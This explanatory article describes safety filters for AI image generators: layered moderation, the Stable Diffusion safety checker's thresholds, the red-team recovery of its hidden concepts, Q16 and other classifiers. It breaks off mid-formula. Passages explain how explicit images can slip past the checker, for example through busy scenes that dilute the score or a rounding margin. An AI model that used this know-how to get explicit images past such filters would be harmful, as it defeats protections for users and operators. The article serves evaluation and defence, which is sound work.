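# Safety checkers and NSFW classifiers for image generators, and how to test them against adaptive attacks

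## What is an output filter, and where does it sit in an image generator?

An output filter is a classifier that checks a generated image before the user sees it and blocks the image if it seems to show something the operator prohibits. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "allowed" and "prohibited". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all run output filters on their text-to-image generators, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. People often call these filters NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers. NSFW usually means sexual content, though some authors also use it for violence and other disturbing material. The best-known output filter is the "safety checker" that ships with Stable Diffusion, a generator anyone can download. Researchers also often use Q16, a classifier that flags images as morally negative.

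Operators have to automate the job because there are too many images for human reviewers to check first. Users of OpenAI's services make about 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Most of those users never notice the filter, but a few want what it blocks and keep changing their requests until something gets through. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs or adjusts it in response to the particular defence it faces.

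### One request, layer by layer

When someone types a prompt into a hosted service, which runs on the operator's computers, a prompt filter first checks the text before any image exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a public account of that model's risks and safeguards, calls this stage "upstream refusals", in which classifiers check requests and the service refuses those that break policy. If the user uploads a photograph to edit, the service checks that too. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI compares the digital fingerprints of uploads with those of known images and runs a separate classifier to find images not already known.

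The next layer is inside the generator, which developers can train to decline a request or answer it with a harmless version. Google Cloud's documentation distinguishes this "model refusal", which usually produces a sentence of text, from filtering, which returns a code for the reason. If a chat model generates the image, it can consider the earlier conversation as well as the last prompt.

Refusals can block acceptable requests as well as prohibited ones. OpenAI (2025) measured this for GPT-4o's image generator, using conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding prohibited output and 0.941 for not refusing acceptable requests. With the chat model's own refusals added, the scores were 0.971 and 0.856. Read as shares, prohibited output fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while wrongful refusals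 rose from about 6% to about 14%.

If no earlier check has stopped the request, the model makes the picture and the output filter examines it. Many output filters receive only the pixels. OpenAI's current filter is a vision-language model, which reads images together with text and can therefore apply a written policy. The same model also checks the inputs. Users learn little from a block. For example, in *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, the poster asked for six images and received only an error message that gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual".

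Account monitoring comes last and covers a longer period. Fifty slightly different attempts at the same forbidden picture may each look harmless, and only the account's record shows that they belong together. Microsoft looks at customers' patterns of use as well as single prompts and outputs, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds continuing misuse.

### How noise becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion and many other generators are diffusion models. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the method. During training, the developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes random noise into it over many steps, until only noise remains. The mixture at step t is

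x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go by. A neural network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε; its training error is the squared difference between the true noise and its guess. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. An early and influential version took 1,000 steps, and later ones skip most of them.

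A mechanism called cross-attention feeds an encoded form of the prompt into the network at each step. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model, the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

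The prompt influences the image but doesn't fully determine it. The same words with different starting noise give a different image, and the model fills in whatever the words leave open, such as clothing, posture and background, based on patterns learned in training. Some generators work differently. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as embedded in the chat model itself. An output filter can handle both kinds of generator the same way because it needs only the finished image.

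### What a prompt filter misses

A prompt filter runs before the image exists, so it has to predict from the text whether the image will be prohibited. It can miss a prohibited image because the prompt was worded indirectly, or because the prompt was innocent and the model added prohibited content the user didn't request.

OpenAI has published figures on how far the two checks overlap. For Images 2.0, the company wrote prompts meant to draw out prohibited pictures, generated 3,112 images, and had an automated grader judge each one, taking the consensus of ten judgements. The grader found 685 violations. The prompt layer would have stopped 529 of these and the image layer 598. Together they would have stopped 658 and missed 27. Only the image layer would have stopped 129 of the violations, nearly a fifth of the total, and only the prompt layer would have stopped another 60.

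The model's "thinking" mode reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn bad requests into safe ones. Violations were much rarer in this mode, at 464 in 6,944 images. But the prompt layer caught fewer than half of those, and the share that only the image layer caught rose to 40%. The trained model may have already made the blatant requests safe, leaving those whose wording gave few signs of a violation. OpenAI made these measurements with its own grader on prompts fixed in advance, so they are better evidence of how the layers divide the work than of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

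How much the filters have to block also depends on the subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks down the results by policy area for the Sunburst version of that model. Of the prompts aimed at hateful images, 87.7% produced a safe picture and the text and image filters blocked 11.9%. Of those aimed at sexual images, 10.4% produced a safe picture and the filters blocked 89.1%.

The 60 violations that only the prompt layer caught show that images, like prompts, can lack information needed to identify a violation. For example, a picture of a person in a swimsuit does not show whether the person is real or agreed to be depicted that way. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that examines uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits. Google divides its checks by category. It checks only the prompt for personal information and toxic or vulgar language, only the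 finished image for forbidden faces, and both for sexual, violent and hateful content.

Animation adds a further difficulty because a clip can break the rules through its motion or the order of its frames even if every frame would pass by itself. OpenAI, whose Images 2.6 makes short looping clips, has added controls for this but concedes that such violations remain hard to detect, as reported in Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026).

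### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most classifiers give an image a score, and the filter blocks the image if the score is above a set threshold. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers one of Google's image generators, includes a sample response that scores a picture 0.1 for "Porn" and 0.2 for "Violence". Google lets customers choose how strictly to filter, and a customer who asks for four pictures may get only two because the others scored too high. Other operators use levels instead of decimals. The filter described in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks medium and high by default.

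Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter will let through some prohibited images (false negatives) and block some permitted ones (false positives). The false-negative rate is the share of prohibited images in a test set that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted images that it blocks. Precision, recall and F1, the usual summary measures, also depend on counts of these errors. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. On Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* that Google's image model had begun to reject ordinary product pictures. At OpenAI's volume, if nearly all requests are harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% would block about 40 million harmless pictures a week, which gives operators a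 strong reason not to set their thresholds as low as they could.

Changing a filter's threshold can't make it catch a category that its classifier doesn't score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that other companies can build into their products. It has 13 categories but applies only six of them to images, all under self-harm, sexual content and violence. It scores hate and harassment only in text, so a developer who used it to screen images would get no hate score for a swastika.

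### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

Many image filters get their scores from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained so that an image's embedding is close to the embedding of a sentence that describes it. A program can therefore measure how closely an image matches a phrase by comparing their embeddings.

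The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, a picture might have the embedding a = (3, 4) and a phrase the embedding b = (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the phrase's embedding were (4, −3) instead, the vectors would be at right angles and the sum would be 12 − 12 = 0, giving a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have more entries (768 in a common version of CLIP), but the calculation is the same.

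A simple filter can embed the picture and a phrase for something forbidden, then block the picture if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a threshold. The Stable Diffusion safety checker does roughly that with 17 blocked concepts. Q16 compares the picture's embedding with two reference embeddings, one for each verdict, and returns the verdict whose embedding is nearer. Other filters pass the picture's embedding to a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

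*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of image safety classifiers, tested five conventional classifiers, four of which are built on CLIP. Building on CLIP saves a great deal of training, because CLIP has already learned what most things look like. It also means that these filters share a weakness. If two pictures get almost the same embedding, no filter that works from the embedding alone can reliably tell them apart.

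### Hosted services and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the operator runs the filter. On a hosted service, the user sends a prompt and gets back a picture or a refusal. The user cannot alter the filter and often does not know the scores it assigns. The operator can retrain it at any time.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, so anyone can download them and run the generator at home. Stable Diffusion is the standard example. The CompVis model card warns that the training data contain adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". The safety checker is one such mechanism, but people who run the model on their own computers control the program and can remove the checker. There is also no operator to monitor how they use the model.

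Whether a user can remove the safety checker depends on who runs the code. If a company offers Stable Diffusion through a website with the checker switched on, its customers face the filter as they would on any hosted service. Evidence about how hard the checker is to fool is therefore relevant to that company, but it matters little for someone running a copy at home, who can simply remove the checker.

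### Who decides what is unsafe

A classifier enforces a definition of unsafe content that someone has chosen. *UnsafeBench* (Qu et al.) takes its definition from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, which has 11 categories. Several other studies have also used this policy.

| Category | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, likening groups of people to animals or objects |
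| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying an individual |
| Violence | Violent acts, and the suffering or humiliation of others |
| Self-harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders and similar |
| Sexual | Nudity, sexual acts or services, and anything else meant to arouse |
| Shocking | Bodily fluids, obscene gestures and other subjects likely to disgust |
| Illegal activity | Drug use, theft, vandalism and other crimes |
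| Deception | Major conspiracies, and events tied to major ongoing geopolitical events |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests and other possible campaign material |
| Public and personal health | Preventing, diagnosing, treating or spreading disease, and people who are ill |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content |

Several of these categories include images that are not dangerous to look at, such as a photograph of a ballot box or a vaccination. They make sense as limits on what a company wants its tool to produce. Qu and colleagues labelled 487 images unsafe on political grounds and 279 on health grounds, and a filter built to detect nudity would pass most of them even when working correctly. Policies also differ between companies and change over time. OpenAI revised this policy in January 2024, and Google has a category that blocks any face if the customer's settings disallow faces.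 Whether a picture counts as a false negative therefore depends on the policy in force.

Written definitions do not settle every case. Three *UnsafeBench* authors labelled images using the policy's definitions, and their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Art is one of the hard cases, and Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in a painting. For their own labels, they judged each picture by its content and intention, regardless of style.

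## How does the Stable Diffusion safety checker decide?

The Stable Diffusion safety checker measures how closely a finished picture matches 17 sexual words and phrases, and blocks the picture if any match is close enough. If the picture also resembles a child, a slightly weaker match is enough to block it. The checker receives only the picture, not the prompt. Hugging Face (2023), which maintains the Diffusers library for running image generators, publishes the checker's code, so anyone can follow the calculation.

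### From picture to verdict

The checker uses CLIP to compute the picture's embedding, then compares it with 20 others that the developers computed in advance by running short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Seventeen of the phrases describe content to block. The other three describe children, and the code labels them "special care" concepts. Each of the 20 embeddings has its own threshold.

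Each comparison is a cosine similarity. (The code names the function "cosine_distance", but a higher number means a closer match.) The program begins with the three special-care concepts. If the picture's similarity to any of them is above that concept's threshold, the program sets a number called the adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0. The program then calculates a score for each of the 17 blocked concepts:

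score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

It rounds each score to three decimal places and blocks the picture if at least one score is above zero.

Adding 0.01 to every score is the same as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A special-care match has no other effect, so an ordinary photograph of a child passes unless it also comes close to one of the sexual concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, explain this step correctly in their main text, but their pseudocode reverses it and sets the adjustment to 0 after a match.

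Here are four cases with invented numbers. One concept has a threshold of 0.195, and the picture is far from the other 16.

| Similarity | Special-care match | Score | Rounded score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1900 | No | −0.0050 | −0.005 | Passes |
| 0.1900 | Yes | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Blocked |
| 0.1954 | No | 0.0004 | 0.000 | Passes |
| 0.1957 | No | 0.0007 | 0.001 | Blocked |

Because of the rounding, a picture can exceed a threshold by nearly 0.0005 and still pass. The same file contains a second version of the checker for ONNX, a format that lets models run in other software. That version doesn't round, so it would block the picture in the third row. Such cases must be rare, but two services running "the safety checker" can produce different results for the same picture.

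The real thresholds are close together. Rando and colleagues list values from 0.18 to 0.22 for the 17 blocked concepts, with nine of them at 0.19. These similarities are low, since 0.19 means an angle of about 79 degrees between the two vectors. CLIP usually gives even a picture and an accurate caption a similarity far below 1, so the developers had to fit all their thresholds into a narrow range. An adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of that range. The developers apparently set the thresholds by hand. The Hugging Face user natolambert called them "hand-engineered" in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to Stable Diffusion's model card.

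The developers suggest in a code comment that operators who want a stricter filter can raise the adjustment's starting value from 0, though this also blocks more harmless pictures. But a special-care match replaces whatever value the adjustment had with 0.01. If an operator had raised the starting value to 0.02, pictures that resembled a child would get a more lenient test than other pictures, which is the opposite of what the special-care step is for. In the ONNX version, the starting value affects only the three special-care comparisons, so raising it would leave most pictures facing the same thresholds as before. An operator who wants a stricter filter therefore has to edit the later steps as well.

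When the checker blocks a picture, the user gets a black image instead. The original code, reproduced in Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, also displays a warning that the picture may be NSFW and suggests a different prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). By then the program has identified which of the 17 concepts the picture matched, but it returns only a yes or no.

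### The undisclosed concepts

The developers released the 20 embeddings without the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered most of the phrases using only public files. They ran a long list of candidate words through the same CLIP text encoder and looked for embeddings identical to the released ones. This took about a minute on a graphics card that could be rented for less than a dollar. They identified 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the released embeddings. They also identified two of the three special-care concepts exactly and came close to the third.

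After publishing, Rando and colleagues learned that LAION, whose image collection Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion, had put a plain list of the concepts in a public repository. The list confirmed the matches and supplied the missing phrases. Stable Diffusion's developers hadn't mentioned it when asked directly about the hidden concepts. The list has five special-care concepts, but the checker uses only three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

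All 17 blocked concepts are sexual. They include "nude", "porn", "explicit content" and the names of several body parts. Many nearly repeat each other, so the list is narrower than its length suggests. A few, such as "nsfw" and "uncensored", could in principle apply to violence too, but Rando and colleagues found that the checker did nothing to stop violence or gore, including violent pictures of children. The special-care step doesn't help, because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. The checker covers one of the 11 categories in the OpenAI policy that Qu and colleagues used for *UnsafeBench*.

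### Why a busy scene gets a lower score

CLIP gives the whole picture a single embedding. Explicit content that fills the frame largely determines the direction of that embedding, but if it is one detail among many, the embedding also has to represent the rest of the scene and points less strongly towards the sexual concept. A picture can still break a policy against explicit images even if most of what it shows is harmless.

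A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Treat the picture's embedding as the sum of two vectors of equal length, p for the prohibited figure and q for the rest of the scene, and suppose they are at right angles. Let p have a similarity of 0.26 to the blocked concept and q a similarity of 0. The sum is √2 times as long as p, but its dot product with the concept is no larger than p's was. The similarity therefore falls to

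0.26 / √2 ≈ 0.184

With a threshold of 0.19, the checker would block the figure by itself but pass the whole scene. If the scene had three other elements as prominent as the figure, and all four had embeddings at right angles to one another, the similarity would fall to 0.26/√4 = 0.13. CLIP doesn't combine the contents of a picture this neatly, and some surroundings, such as suggestive ones, would raise the score. But any filter that compares one embedding of the whole image with a fixed phrase has the same problem to some degree.

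Rando and colleagues confirmed that the weakness matters in practice. With an ordinary user's access and no knowledge of the hidden concepts, they found a prompt whose explicit images got past the checker about half the time. They don't report how many images they tested, and they chose the prompt to show the problem, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the checker misses explicit images in general.

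They suggest dividing each picture into parts and checking each part separately. This would stop harmless surroundings from lowering the score, but the filter would have more chances to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly blocked 1% of harmless parts, and its errors on different parts were independent, it would wrongly block nearly 10% of harmless pictures divided into ten parts. They also suggest training CLIP further so that explicit details have more influence on the embedding, or adding a prompt filter, which has the blind spots described earlier.

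### Harmless pictures it blocks

The checker also blocks pictures that contain nothing explicit. Rando and colleagues generated 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, each from different starting noise, and the checker blocked eight. When they changed the subject to Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, it blocked none. All the blocked pictures shown in the paper exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also came close to the thresholds for "uncensored" and "18+".

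The swimsuit can't be the whole explanation, because the other people wore one too. CLIP places pictures of Trump unusually close to "nsfw", presumably because of the text paired with such pictures in its training data. Fifteen images are too few for a reliable error rate, but the comparison shows that whether the checker flags a picture can depend on who is in it, which nobody could have predicted from the list of 17 phrases.

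Other false positives are harder to explain. The checker blocked some abstract images that matched both a special-care concept and "nude". It also blocked an image that Boykis generated from a prompt about dolphins to illustrate a blog post. The program doesn't report which concept an image matched, so Boykis couldn't easily find out why it was blocked. Rando and colleagues published a tool that shows which concepts an image matches.

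*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) presents a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate images. It uses Q16 and a nudity detector for evaluation rather than the safety checker, because the checker has a high false-positive rate.

### Should the concepts have been secret?

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The model card text that natolambert proposed gives a different reason, to make it less likely that someone would reverse-engineer the filter.

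Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users is a reasonable aim but think the drawbacks are greater. They are mainly concerned about developers who build products on Stable Diffusion. A developer who doesn't know what the checker covers can't tell whether a product needs further filters, and might easily assume that something called a safety checker would stop gore. A company could also use an undisclosed list for censorship by adding concepts that have nothing to do with safety. The researchers cite the long-standing cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They want developers to document their filters, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones.

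Judging by this case, they have the better argument. One sentence explaining that the checker covers sexual content but not violence would have given developers the most important fact without exposing anyone to an explicit word. As for reverse-engineering, anyone who downloads the checker can score as many pictures as they like without knowing the phrases, and can recover the phrases for less than a dollar. The secrecy therefore hindered developers acting in good faith more than it hindered attackers.

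The argument is less clear for hosted services, although Rando and colleagues apply it there too and criticise OpenAI for not disclosing exactly which concepts its DALL·E filter blocked. Attackers can't examine a hosted classifier directly, so publishing its thresholds or training details could make attacks easier. Publishing the categories it covers reveals much less, and those are what most developers want to know.

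Outsiders also had little time to examine the checker before the public release. Stability AI, which launched Stable Diffusion, announced a controlled release to researchers on August 10, 2022 and released the model to everyone 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the checker only three days before the public release.

### What the model card leaves out

A model card is a standard document in which developers describe what a model is for, how they trained it and how well it performs. The checker had no model card when Rando and colleagues examined it in September 2022. It has one now, but CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* contains little about the checker itself. It identifies the parent model, a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, and states that the checker is meant for use with the Diffusers library. It gives the checker's purpose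 as identifying NSFW images but doesn't define NSFW, which here means only sexual content.

The card has "More information needed" in most of its other fields, including the developer, licence, training data, test data, metrics and results. It doesn't list the 17 concepts or the thresholds, and it gives no false-positive or false-negative rate, so researchers such as Qu and colleagues had to measure the checker's F1 scores and robust accuracy themselves.

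The most detailed passage in the card comes from CLIP's documentation. OpenAI found large differences by race and gender when it had CLIP sort photographs of people into derogatory categories, and these differences changed with the choice of categories. It also found that CLIP classified people's ages correctly about 63% of the time, compared with more than 96% for gender. The age figure is relevant because the special-care step relies on CLIP to recognise children, but it doesn't show how often CLIP mistakes a child for an adult, since a wrong answer might only confuse two groups of adults. CompVis reports no test of the special-care step itself.

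### Filters in newer open-weight models

Not all later open-weight generators came with the checker. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked for a version that would work with Stable Diffusion XL, a later, larger model. Someone replied, confirming that the Diffusers pipeline for that model didn't include the checker and explaining how to attach the old one.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, is led by Robin Rombach, first author of the paper behind Stable Diffusion. The company offers open weights for FLUX 3 Image Klein and for two families from the previous generation, FLUX.2 dev and FLUX.2 klein. The model card for the larger FLUX.2 family, *FLUX.2-dev*, describes filters that check prompts and images for NSFW content and for material that infringes intellectual property, but it doesn't specify what NSFW covers.

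These filters seem to work differently from the 2022 checker. *A beginner's guide to the Flux-Content-Filter model by Lucataco on Replicate*, from aimodels-fyi, describes a repackaged FLUX filter that uses Pixtral-12B, a vision-language model. The filter checks images for NSFW content, copyrighted material and public figures, and its default NSFW threshold is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold isn't comparable with the safety checker's 0.19, which is a cosine similarity. The guide is a brief third-party summary and gives no error rates.

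The companies' licences now also deal with filtering, with different requirements for different models:

| Model | Filters supplied | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev and FLUX.2 klein 9B | Prompt and image filters | Filter for unlawful or infringing content, or review images before sharing or displaying them |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Prompt and image filters | Nothing specific to filters, though the company encourages their use |
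| Ideogram 4 | Code that connects to an outside company's prompt and image filters | Take suitable safety measures, including filters and human oversight, and leave the company's own measures in place |

The terms in the first row come from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*. Users don't have to choose the company's own filters, which it offers "as is" with no promise that they work. The licence sets no maximum error rate, so a weak filter might satisfy it. Its standard also differs from an NSFW filter's, because a picture of an adult nude can be lawful and a harmless-looking picture of a cartoon character might infringe copyright. Under the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, businesses that pay to use the dev models in their products have a similar duty to filter or review.

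Black Forest Labs may contact known users of FLUX.2 dev at random to check that they have filters or a review process. That could influence a business with a public website, but the company has no comparable way to find someone who runs the model privately. The smallest model, which is the easiest to run at home, doesn't come with a requirement to have filters or review. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B*, the company released the 4B models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and only encourages people to use filters with them.

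Ideogram, another developer of image generators, uses a remote service. According to Ideogram's *Safety*, the code for Ideogram 4 sends each prompt and finished picture to Hive, a content moderation company, and rejects whatever Hive flags. This screening requires the user to sign up with Hive and enter access keys. Without the keys, the model runs unscreened, which Ideogram calls an unsupported configuration. The licence prohibits users from disabling the company's safety measures (Ideogram, 2026). Hive keeps its classifiers on its own computers, so users can't examine them as Rando and colleagues examined the safety checker, and attackers can't study them offline. The disadvantage is that every picture has to go to a third party.

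Because people can remove these filters from a private copy, Ideogram and Black Forest Labs also try to make the generator itself less able to produce prohibited images. Rando and colleagues had recommended removing sensitive material from the training data, which they thought would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. Both companies filter their training data and then train the finished model further to suppress prohibited content. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that this further training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the FLUX.2 models. The outside testers the company hired looked for sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. They did not test whether someone could undo the protection by training the model again.

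## What do Q16 and other image classifiers look for?

Q16 flags pictures that resemble photographs people have rated as morally bad, such as scenes of violence, cruelty or humiliation. That covers much of what the Stable Diffusion safety checker isn't designed to detect, but Q16's training data included almost no sexual images. Other classifiers also have gaps, mostly because of the pictures their developers used for training. Vision-language classifiers are more flexible because an operator can edit the written policy they apply, but they cost more to run and don't always follow the policy.

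### A tool for documenting datasets

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16 to help people document collections of training images. The name refers to a question in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021), which proposes that anyone who publishes a dataset should answer a standard list of questions about it. Question 16 asks whether the data might offend, insult or threaten viewers, or otherwise make them anxious. Nobody can answer that by hand for a large collection. The creators of RedCaps, a set of 12 million images, looked through 50,000 of them and found one with nudity.

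Schramowski and colleagues taught Q16 what counts as inappropriate using the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which psychologists published in 2018. The psychologists asked 476 people, mostly in the United States, to find pictures that illustrated moral concepts such as harm, discrimination and exploitation. They removed duplicates, pictures with restrictive licences and anything that wasn't a photograph, which left 2,941 images. Then 2,716 people rated how moral or immoral the content was. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as negative and the 712 above 3.5 as positive, and left out the 1,267 in between. SMID contains almost no sexual images, as Helff, Friedrich and colleagues noted in *LlavaGuard* (2024) when they reused it for a later classifier.

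### Two learned vectors

Q16's training starts from two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same sentence with "negative". CLIP's text encoder turns each into an embedding. Even before any tuning, labeling each SMID image by the embedding it was closer to worked about as well as a conventional image classifier that the researchers had trained on the full set. They then improved the two embeddings by adjusting their numbers directly, a technique called prompt tuning. CLIP's own weights don't change.

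For a picture x and a class vector z, let sim(x, z) be the cosine similarity between the picture's CLIP embedding and z. A function called softmax turns the two similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

ŷ_neg = exp(sim(x, z_neg)) / [exp(sim(x, z_neg)) + exp(sim(x, z_pos))]

ŷ_pos = 1 − ŷ_neg

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels:

L = −(1/|X|) Σ y log ŷ

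The sum covers both classes for every picture in a batch X, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Suppose a negative picture has similarities of 0.25 to the negative vector and 0.20 to the positive one. Its probability of being negative is 0.512, and it contributes −log 0.512 = 0.67 to the sum. Training moves the vectors to make L as small as possible. If the similarities become 0.35 and 0.10, the probability rises to 0.562 and the contribution falls to 0.58. The paper's formula for the best vectors has "arg max", which would pick the largest loss, so this must be a slip for "arg min".

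Once training ends, the verdict is simpler than the formulas suggest. Let u be the picture's embedding and n and p the negative and positive vectors, all scaled to length 1. Q16 flags the picture if u · n > u · p, which is the same as

u · (n − p) > 0

Q16 therefore classifies every image using a single direction in CLIP's space, n − p. The safety checker has 17 thresholds that an operator could lower, but Q16 as published has no adjustable threshold. To make it stricter, an operator could replace the fixed cutoff of 0 with a small negative number or train new vectors on different examples. The learned vectors also no longer correspond to any phrase, so nobody could recover a list of Q16's concepts as Rando and colleagues did for the safety checker.

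### What Q16 flagged

Schramowski and colleagues tested Q16 by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the images into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The best version was right 96.3% of the time, while a conventional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reached at most 85%. With CLIP, about 60 training images were enough to exceed 90%. That is hardly enough to teach a program what cruelty looks like, so CLIP must have already learned most of the distinction from its captions, and training on the SMID images mainly identified which direction to use.

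The 96.3% applies only to pictures on which the raters had a clear average opinion, because the researchers had dropped the middle 43% of SMID. A filter also has to classify pictures like the ones they dropped. Helff and colleagues measured 69.7% for Q16 on their own test set, even though it included some images that Q16 had seen in training.

The researchers then ran Q16 on ImageNet, where it flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million images, or 3%. The classes with the most flagged images were gasmasks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). Q16 also flagged 554 images of ticks and 397 of spiders. Most people find these things unpleasant or associate them with harm, but few would want a filter to block every picture of a spider. Other flagged images do call for attention, including swastikas, people in Ku Klux Klan robes, a bathtub stained with blood and a misogynistic image that an earlier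 survey by hand had missed. SMID lacks sexual images, but Q16 still flagged some explicit nudity, probably because CLIP places such pictures near other things that people disapprove of.

For ImageNet, the researchers used a slightly different classifier from the one that had scored 96.3%. They retrained the vectors, using only images rated below 1.5 as negative examples. Their public code uses a larger version of CLIP by default. "Q16" therefore refers to several classifiers, and anyone reporting a Q16 result should state which one they ran.

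Schramowski and colleagues wanted people to review the images Q16 flagged before any were removed, since its classifications mainly reflect the moral views of SMID's raters. To speed up the review, they had another model write ten captions for each flagged image. The need for review was clear in OpenImages, another large collection, where Q16 flagged 43,395 images. Among them were bloodied faces, some with zombie make-up and others with real wounds. An output filter that automatically blocks every image Q16 flags skips this review.

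### Classifiers with fixed categories

Several other classifiers appear often in research on image generators. Qu and colleagues set out how three of them work:

| Classifier | Design | Training images | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Two learned vectors on top of CLIP | 1,674 photographs with moral ratings | Harm, cruelty, degradation and other content that people rate as immoral |
| NudeNet | A network trained from scratch, without CLIP | About 160,000 images with automatic labels, including drawings | Sexually explicit content |
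| LAION's NSFW detector | A small three-layer network on top of CLIP | About 242,000 images from LAION's web collections | Sexual content and nudity |
| MultiHeaded | Five small classifiers on top of CLIP | 800 AI-generated images | Sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content, each with its own verdict |

NudeNet also includes a second program that finds the explicit areas within a picture, which should help with busy scenes that the safety checker can miss. But NudeNet was trained only on its own set of images, so it doesn't benefit from CLIP's broad training as the other three do. Because MultiHeaded builds on CLIP, 800 examples were enough to train it on five categories. To add a sixth, its developers would still need a new set of labelled images and another small classifier.

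LAION's detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. LAION offered it to people who wanted to filter its image collections, and hasn't explained how it selected the training images. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested it on harmless pictures, using a threshold of 0.7. The detector wrongly flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 7.5% of those in a web collection of pictures with people. It flagged women much more often than men, even when they were eating or playing sport. The pixels that contributed most to the mistakes were often in women's faces. The detector seems to have learned to treat a woman in the picture as a sign of sexual content, presumably because so many of its explicit training images showed women.

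No single classifier covers everything, so researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it. This covers both violence and nudity, but it also combines the false positives of the two, so a picture of a gas mask is still counted as unsafe. Neither classifier can apply a rule such as "nudity is allowed in medical textbooks", because its only input is the picture.

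### Classifiers that read a policy

A vision-language classifier receives a picture, a written policy and a question about whether the picture breaks the policy. It outputs text, which the operator's software has to turn into a decision.

Google's ShieldGemma 2, a model with 4 billion parameters (another word for weights), does this with a single word. The ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, trained it to begin each answer with "Yes" or "No". The software calculates a score from how likely the model was to produce each word:

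score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

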